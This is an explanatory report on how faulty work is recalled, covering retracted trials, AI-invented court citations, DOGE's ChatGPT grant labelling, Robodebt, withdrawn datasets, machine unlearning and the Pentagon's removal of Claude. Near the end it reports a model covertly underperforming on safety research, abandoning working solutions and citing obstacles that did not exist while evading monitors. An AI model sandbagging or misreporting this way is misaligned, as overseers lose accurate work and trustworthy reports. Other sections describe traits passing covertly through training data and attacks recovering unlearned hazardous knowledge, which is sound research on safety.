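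The study is the first in a project called VITALITY. Xu and colleagues searched for everything that cited any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials, and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They then recalculated the 3,902 affected meta-analyses they could exactly reproduce, leaving out the retracted trials.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
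|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five results kept both their direction and their significance when recalculated, so most results that depend on a bad trial need rechecking but little repair. Nobody can tell which ones need more repair until someone redoes the calculation, and the search alone is a lot of work. The team sorted through 82,398 citations, about 97 for each review they were looking for, and 60 trained student volunteers extracted the data.

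No review in the study pooled data from 1,018 of the retracted trials, and all 847 reviews drew on the other 312. Xu and colleagues' average of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial covers only the trials that a review included. Removing the retracted trials was more likely to change the direction of the effect in small meta-analyses, with odds 2.63 times as high for those with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. In 205 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence.

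In 68 of the reviews, the retracted trials had changed a result enough to reverse its apparent meaning. Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on those reviews. A document that draws on one of these reviews doesn't necessarily make a wrong recommendation. One anaesthesia guideline, for instance, cites a review with a distorted comparison of two nausea drugs but doesn't use that comparison. However, the count leaves out guidelines that used a retracted trial directly, and nobody has counted the patients affected.

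Better checking by reviewers would have prevented only part of this. About 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had retracted one of their trials, so the reviewers could have known, but the rest came out before any retraction. Half the trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before retraction, and a quarter for more than seven years.

Few people acted on the retraction once it came. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 5% of systematic reviews were corrected afterwards. Medical research has formal citations and public databases of retractions, so work that relies on a retracted paper is much easier to find than work that relies on an ordinary office report. If corrections are this rare in medicine, a company that withdraws an AI-written market analysis probably shouldn't expect its staff to revisit the plans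 they based on it.

### Invented citations

Courts have become the best place to observe faulty AI documents, because lawyers have to cite earlier decisions and their opponents have a reason to look them up. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which now lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. Most concern people who represented themselves. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, by the barrister Lee (2026), counts both confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom.

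These are the fabrications that somebody noticed, usually before a judge had relied on them. At that stage, a recall mostly means striking out the fake citation and penalising whoever filed it. Even then, the correction can fail. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group, caught citing fake cases, had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

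A draft is harder to recall once a judge has signed it. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the wife asked a trial judge to reopen the divorce. The judge refused and signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. Withdrawing the draft would then have achieved nothing because the order had its own legal force, so the wife had to appeal. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had produced the citations, but the lawyer hadn't confirmed it.

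Lawyers in other cases can also come to rely on a ruling. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations. Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had already cited it. Neals later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT.

It is harder to tell what depends on a false citation in a commissioned report. The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that don't exist and an invented passage from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

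The government department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations with such foundations. The department's position would make sense if the recommendations came from interviews and data, and someone added the references afterwards. In that case, the references were never the real basis for the recommendations, and readers can't see what was. If a conclusion stays the same after its cited evidence is removed, either it rests on something undisclosed or someone needs to argue for it again.

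### Small-language Wikipedias

Wikipedia volunteers can use machine translation to produce articles in a language they don't know, and if the language has few speakers online, there may be nobody to notice the errors. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers knew the editions well, but their estimates weren't based on a random sample.

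The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia shows how far a cleanup may have to go. When Kenneth Wehr took over managing it, he deleted almost everything, because people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it. More machine-made text followed. Wehr eventually asked for the edition to be closed, and the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages agreed in 2025.

AI developers still have the copies of a Wikipedia article they downloaded before it was deleted. For some small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so translation systems learn from it, and volunteers then use those systems to write more articles. A mistranslated word can therefore return to Wikipedia after an editor has removed it.

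### Documents that change as AI edits them

In all these cases, the document was faulty from the start, but an AI can also damage a sound document while working on it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), using 19 models and 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

They avoided needing experts to grade the results by pairing each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files into one in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original. Each test chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, with a new session for each edit and no human check in between. A program written for each field then compared the content with the original. In a recipe, the program would penalise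 changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams, but not to 0.2 kilograms.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Tests with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the exception, since 17 of the 19 preserved it almost perfectly.

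Individual documents mostly came through several round trips nearly intact and then lost a great deal in one, although the averages suggest a slow decay. Laban and colleagues count a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip as a critical failure (the "large loss" in the table), and such failures explain about 80% of the total damage. So a manager who checks the first few edits closely may find nothing wrong and stop checking too soon. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is harder to spot.

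Sudden failures could make a recall easier if the company has kept every version of the document. Suppose an AI garbles the travel expenses in a set of accounts at the twelfth edit. A budget based on the sixth version is fine, and only work based on versions saved after the error needs checking. If the company saved only the latest file, it can't tell which work used the garbled figures and has to recheck everything.

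The 25% figure comes from a benchmark that Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes as a deliberate stress test. The paper also points out that commercial products add checks, specialised tools and human oversight, so the figure shouldn't be read as the damage that AI does in ordinary offices. However, in the researchers' own basic setup, four GPT models scored about six points lower on average when they could read and write files and run code. The models are also improving fast. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT 4o in the table, and newer models have appeared since.

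Users don't seem confident that they would catch the worst errors. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gave 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents depart from what people asked for. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, so they don't measure how often people miss such failures.

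### Who pays for the checking

If the sender of a document doesn't check it, someone else eventually has to. *AI Debt (2026)* uses "AI debt" to mean the work of correcting AI output that people produced faster than they validated it. Like technical debt, it has principal and interest. But in Cunningham's account of technical debt, the team that took the shortcut later had to fix it, while the person who creates AI debt often leaves it to judges, teachers, clients or colleagues.

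Suppose a manager has an AI write a 20-page report in ten minutes and sends it to 12 colleagues. Each spends half an hour checking the figures they need. Together they spend six hours, partly on the same figures, because none of them knows what the others have checked. The manager could perhaps have checked the whole report in two hours. The AI appears to have saved most of a day if only the manager's time is counted.

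The proposed remedies include a register of unchecked work, automatic tests of citations, and rights for the people who receive the work. Citation tests look the most practical because a program can check whether a case exists, though checking whether the case supports the argument is much harder to automate.

As with the currency module, a sender who bears only part of the harm from a faulty document has too little reason to recall it, and may not learn how much the recipients checked it.

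### Reversing a decision

In the spring of 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting office, checked grants awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For grants that the agency's own staff had not connected with DEI, Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE reviewers, pasted short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't define the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

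Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. In the first days of April, more than 1,400 recipients received notices ending grants worth over $100 million. The notices carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He had asked DOGE to spare some of the grants, and DOGE had refused.

Thirteen months later, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, New York federal judge McMahon (2026) declared the cancellations unlawful. McMahon held that the government had discriminated against particular viewpoints and groups, and that DOGE had no authority to choose the grants. The cancellations would therefore have been unlawful even if ChatGPT's labels had been accurate. Besides ChatGPT, DOGE used keyword searches and the agency staff's own ratings to make the lists.

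Reversing the decisions began with finding out how the government had made them. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT, only after the judge ordered a fuller search. A record of how the government decided on each cancellation would have saved months of litigation.

Finding the people affected was easy by comparison, because the agency had a list of grants. Reopening their cases was also simpler than it might have been, because the same few people had handled all the grants through one process. The judge could therefore void all the cancellations together without deciding whether each project involved DEI.

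Two older scandals, neither involving generative AI, show what happens when far more people are affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to catch people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. A student might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits. From the student's annual income of A$26,000, the system would assume earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no earnings, and calculate a debt. The student would then have to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years before.

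In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and six months later it announced refunds. The Federal Court later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from around 381,000 of them. It could repay most of them without asking for proof, because its records showed who had paid and how much.

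The Dutch childcare benefits affair was much harder to undo. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for inspection, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The officials inspecting the applications couldn't see why the model had chosen them. But people and laws caused much of the damage, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019.

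The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, when the usual estimate was 26,000 affected parents. Nearly 70,000 eventually applied for redress, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. The government first set aside about €500 million, but within two years its estimate had passed €5 billion. Each victim was entitled to at least €30,000, and those who had lost more needed an individual assessment, which could take years because losses ranged from some savings to a house. The number of decisions is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to reverse. Robodebt had about ten times as many victims, but for most of them the first step was to refund a known sum.

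### What can be put back

A government can restore a legal position almost completely, for example by cancelling a debt, reinstating a grant or reopening a divorce case. It can also return money if the money is still available. In the humanities case, an interim court order in July 2025 barred the agency from committing the cancelled grants' funds to anything else. Without the order, the agency might have promised that money to new recipients, who would have hired staff and started work in good faith, and the court would have had to choose between two innocent groups.

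Restoring the work is slower. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) tells recipients to submit a form showing that they still have the staff and ability to finish the project. The agency may close the grant of any recipient who hasn't responded by 30 November 2026, and it can refuse to reinstate a project that has changed too much or no longer has qualified people. The other recipients get three months to restart, plus extra time based on how much was left when DOGE cancelled the grant. They can claim eligible costs from the cancellation period, but the agency won't increase the grant because of the cancellation.

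Even working out the new deadlines can go wrong. In one of its examples, the agency reinstates a grant at the end of August 2026 and extends it by 19 months. It gives the new end date as November 2027, but 19 months would run to March 2028.

The agency can't return the year itself. Several recipients had arranged their working lives around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, alleged that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her job to work on the book it was funding. Nicole Jenkins, a professor at Howard University, had given up other fellowships, and a new end date doesn't bring those back once they have gone to someone else. In a separate case over federal funding for state humanities councils, a judge ruled in the councils' favour (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). By then, many had laid off staff and cancelled programmes.

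People can also rely in good faith on the faulty decision itself. If the husband in the Georgia case had remarried while the order was in force, reopening the divorce could have affected a new spouse who had done nothing wrong. German law generally protects people who had reason to trust a benefit decision and have already spent the money. If a model mistakenly awarded such a tenant a housing benefit that went on rent, the authority could correct future payments but usually could not recover past ones.

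For much of the remaining harm, money is the only remedy. A refund returns what someone paid, but it doesn't compensate them for months of fear or for the loan they took out to pay the debt. On top of the Robodebt refunds, the Australian government agreed to pay A$112 million in a first settlement and another A$475 million in compensation in 2025. Together, these two payments equal about 78 cents for every dollar it had wrongly collected.

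Some effects also can't be compensated. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In the Netherlands, the authorities took more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the benefits affair into care between 2015 and 2021. The national statistics office couldn't show that the affair was the reason, and some of these families would have had serious problems anyway. It may be impossible to establish what would have happened to any one family without the false accusation, so nobody can say with confidence what the state would have to put right.

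## Datasets and the models trained on them

Nobody can remove a record from a trained AI model the way a reviewer can remove a trial found to be fraudulent from a meta-analysis and recalculate the result. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training record in turn. With records of 8, 4 and 6, the weight goes to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 5. The first record moved the weight by 4, but subtracting 4 at the end gives 1, not the 4 that training on only the second and third records would give. The reliable way to get the correct weight is to train again without the first record, which takes far more computation for a large model with billions of weights.

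Data is also hard to recall because people copy it freely, and those who turn it into new datasets often don't say where it came from.

### From one model's output to the next model's training

In a typical chain, an AI labels or generates data, engineers filter it and merge it with other data, and somebody trains a model on the result. That model then produces data for the next one, and a fault can pass through every step.

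The filtering step often relies on another model. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them working on self-driving vehicles. One engineer's team trains a first model on all its labelled data, runs the model over the same data, and rechecks the labels that disagree most with its predictions. This works well for scattered mistakes. But if the original labels consistently mark cargo bikes as cars, the model will learn to do the same and won't flag those labels. It may instead flag the few cargo bikes that somebody labelled correctly.

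Synthetic data can also look more varied than it is. Another practitioner explained that synthetic examples based on a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows without covering the borderline cases. But one participant trusted distances in synthetic scenes more than outdoor measurements, because the synthetic distances were exact.

Merging datasets makes their origins harder to see. In *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read the documentation of 83 popular datasets that developers use to turn a general language model into an assistant. Tracing each dataset to its sources, and those to their own sources, revealed 430 datasets and 971 links between them. The chains averaged 2.92 steps for mathematics data and 1.05 for general-purpose data.

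Some of these datasets had inherited test questions from their sources. Omni-Math is a collection of olympiad-level problems for testing models, and two training datasets contained about 79% and 58% of it. A third, Caco-1.3M, didn't include Omni-Math directly but drew on those two, and so contained 38% of it. A model trained on Caco-1.3M may score well on Omni-Math because it has memorized the answers, and anyone who chose the model for that score would need to reconsider. Li and colleagues can trace only documented sources, so their graph misses datasets and models whose sources were not declared.

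OpenAI has described a harmless fault that passed from one model to later ones through training data. In November 2025, the company noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a personality users could select. The training had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and some of the models' own answers became training data for later models.

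OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but by the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already training on data that contained many mentions of goblins. A slight tendency to skip a security check would be much harder to find than goblins, which are easy to notice and search for.

### Data cascades

These problems predate chatbots. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and several African countries who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings. They use the term "data cascade" for a chain of harmful effects caused by a data problem. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

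Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on self-reports, so 92% isn't an estimate for AI projects in general. The interviews took place in 2020, and most of the data problems had human causes. The delay in discovering cascades is the finding that applies most directly to AI-made data. Cascades gave few early signs, and teams often discovered them only after deployment, when they had to redo the work or abandon the project.

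The 2026 interviews suggest that finding the cause of a mistake has become harder. Older driving systems had separate parts for seeing, planning and steering, so engineers could test each one. In a system that goes straight from camera images to steering, they have to experiment to find out whether the images, the training data or the model was at fault. Gopinath and colleagues add that often nobody is responsible for the whole chain. One team owns the data, another the model and a third the checks, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

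### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

In 2019 the creators of two large image datasets withdrew them after criticism of how they had collected the pictures. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained faces. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reviewed a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives. Among the sampled papers from 2020, it found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, which suggests several hundred uses that year in total.

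After DukeMTMC was withdrawn, the researchers couldn't find the original anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images, and one of them had always been more popular than the original. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two download sites and in five derived datasets. On GitHub, 20 projects offered models already trained on it, which people could use without seeing the images. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 projects the researchers originally found had kept that restriction.

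Some users may not have known anything was wrong. Microsoft told a reporter only that "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues consider all their counts minimums, because they knew of no systematic way to find every derivative.

A more recent case involves two datasets on stroke and diabetes from Kaggle, a site where people share data and compete to analyse it. Nobody could establish when, where or how the data were collected. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) identified 125 studies that had used these datasets to build medical prediction models. It found evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that developers had built 11 more models into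 apps or websites, and that two stroke calculators were still online.

By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the datasets, according to the Queensland University of Technology (2026). The stroke dataset was still available. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a new preprint that justified using the dataset on the grounds that more than 100 articles already had. That figure came from the researchers warning people about the dataset.

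The article's title refers to a third dataset, which supposedly showed the faces of stroke patients but included celebrities and people with a different condition. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, had told Kaggle that it was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained that it contained the journal's photographs. The page now gives an error message with no explanation, so returning users can't tell from it whether to recheck a model they trained on the data.

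People seem to have uploaded these datasets, and there is no evidence that AI produced them. AI-generated data could spread in the same ways and is much cheaper to make.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that the fault in a bad record isn't always visible, which makes such records harder to remove. They called the effect "subliminal learning", and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

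In one experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and a filter deletes any answer that contains anything except numbers. The researchers then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than it did before this training.

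The effect seemed to require the teacher and student to start from the same base model. We can see why from a simplified version of the theory. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a matrix of how much each weight affects the model's output on the number prompts. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step towards that output (using squared error) changes the student's weights by

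*s = ηJᵀJd*

where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

*d · s = η|Jd|²*

which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's trait, whatever the prompts are about. If the student had started from different weights, it would have a different *J* and the guarantee would disappear. The result covers only one small step, and it doesn't tell us how strong the trait will become.

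Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models too, so the condition doesn't hold strictly. A company recalling a faulty model's data therefore can't safely ignore students built on other base models, even for traits that the data doesn't visibly contain. The study compared students of biased teachers with control students that had learned from unbiased ones. The table covers two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. Its last column includes only the students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect.

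| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

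A shared base model usually makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. With this method, the teacher produces no dataset to recall, so a company would need a record of which model supplied the probabilities.

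Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for training by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when those instructions matched the ones in training, but 12.9% without them, close to the original 8.9%.

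*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, though more data strengthens it. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of one small model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

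Most of these experiments involve small models and preferences for particular animals, so they are weak evidence that a habit of planting security flaws would spread in the same way. But they show that reading or filtering the data can't rule this out. A company that seriously distrusts a model should probably treat all the training data that model produced as suspect, including data on unrelated subjects.

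### Training again without the data

Retraining from scratch without the bad records is the most reliable remedy. This may take an afternoon for a small model, but a single training run for the largest models can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026). The new model will also behave differently in ways unrelated to the fault, so everyone who built on the old one will need to recheck their work.

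Retraining fails if the developer doesn't know which records to leave out. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for mentions of goblins, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Retraining also doesn't repair other models that learned from the old model's output, and each of those would need retraining too.

To stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex instead of retraining the model. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. This was a sensible choice for a harmless quirk, but the habit is still in the weights. If the fault had been dangerous, the company would have been relying on every product to include the instruction.

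### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove an unwanted influence from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods train the model to make certain answers less likely, and others scramble its internal processing when a certain subject comes up. It is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or has only stopped giving it.

Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on questions about hazardous biology. They first asked the questions directly, then tried several ways of extracting the answers, such as misleading conversations and strings of characters designed to get past the model's restrictions. They also asked safe questions on closely related biology. These are the results for one model, Llama-3-8B:

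| Method | Correct when asked directly | Correct under the most successful attack | Correct on related safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

The hazardous questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. RMU and SimNPO look equally good when the questions are asked directly, but under attack SimNPO's model recovered most of the knowledge that the method had seemed to remove. RMU resisted the attack well but also removed most of the safe biology knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, the other model in the study, RMU kept more of the safe knowledge (47%) but also left more of the hazardous knowledge recoverable (36.4% under attack).

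Both are small, older models. Another AI wrote the safe questions, 100 for each subject, and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity. The test also measures whether a model has forgotten a whole subject, while a recall more often requires removing the effect of particular records.

The main problem in unlearning bad records is an incomplete list of them. Suppose an AI mislabelled 1,000 records and engineers find 700. Unlearning methods try to preserve what the model learned from the rest of the data, which here includes the other 300 bad records. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when engineers have identified less than 80% of the bad records. That threshold is hard to meet when nobody noticed the faults at first. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), which introduced this version of the problem, argues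 that a useful method should work from a small representative sample of the bad records.

Proving that unlearning worked is also difficult. The proper comparison is with a model retrained without the data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that such retraining is infeasible for modern language models, so researchers use indirect tests. AI agents complicate testing further because they keep notes and search documents outside the model. An agent could forget a false figure, for example, and then read it again in its own notes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that tests of the model alone can't establish that information is gone from this wider system, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

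### Orders to delete models

A company has little reason to remove a tainted model if others bear most of the harm, but a regulator can force it to. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with data the company had obtained illegally. Another law firm, Locke Lord (2024), describes later orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast.

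Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It can be out of proportion to the fault, because a company that trained a model on 99% lawful data loses the whole model. Customers who built on it also lose it, even if they did nothing wrong. But the order avoids the problem that makes unlearning so difficult, because the regulator doesn't need to show which weights the bad data affected.

A deletion order works only if somebody issues it in time and the company can find every model it covers. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC began investigating in 2019 and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Clarifai certified in April, 12 years after it received the photos, that it had deleted them, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them.

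Nobody had ordered Clarifai to do this. The FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing, and the settlement with OkCupid didn't require anyone to delete data. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* suggests that the agency may order data deletion less often than it did under its previous leadership. Clarifai also said it hadn't shared the photos with anyone else. But as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes, the company didn't say how long the models had been in use, and it is unknown whether other models derived from them still exist.

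## Recalling the work of a model that is no longer trusted

Clarifai could delete the models on its own computers, but not what those models had already produced for other people. Suppose a widely used coding model turns out to have planted security weaknesses on purpose, or an attacker has tampered with it. Shutting it off would still leave thousands of organisations using its programs, reports and datasets, any of which might be compromised.

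Recalling that work would take five steps: identifying what the model made, tracing what depends on it, ranking it by possible harm, replacing or rechecking it, and confirming that no influence remains. Nobody seems to have publicly attempted this for an AI model. The closest cases are the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, which did not include recalling the model's work, and the cleanup of a program called xz in 2024, which dealt with a human attacker's work.

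### Bad work that leaves little to find

How much an organisation has to recall depends on what the model did wrong. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and cite obstacles that didn't exist. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when the stated purpose was making models more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks that for many such tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right.

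The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a recall could exclude its work if someone had recorded which model did what. Finding GPT-6 Astra's affected work would still be slow. It left about 90 of every 100 graded items undone when they were described as safety research, but its results under the other description suggest it would have left about 84 undone anyway. Only about 6 of the 90 failures would then be due to the description, so a team that reran all the failed tasks would mostly find tasks that were too hard for the model. These figures come from tests, and the share in everyday research could be quite different.

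Work in which a model underperformed is hard to recall because the fault may be something missing. If a model wrongly reports that a safety technique doesn't work, the team may drop the technique, and no import or citation leads to that decision. To find it, the team would have to review the ideas it abandoned and check who tested them.

### How the Pentagon withdrew Claude

Until early 2026 the US military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over contract terms, not faults in Claude's work, so the case tests only the withdrawal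 of the model.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military leaders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order extended to systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

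In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon was still testing replacements for its classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved. On 11 October, 219 days after the first order, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact.

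Both men had reasons to describe the change as smooth. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells the Pentagon the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting that had used Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's 90% figure without defining it, so it could refer to systems, users or tasks.

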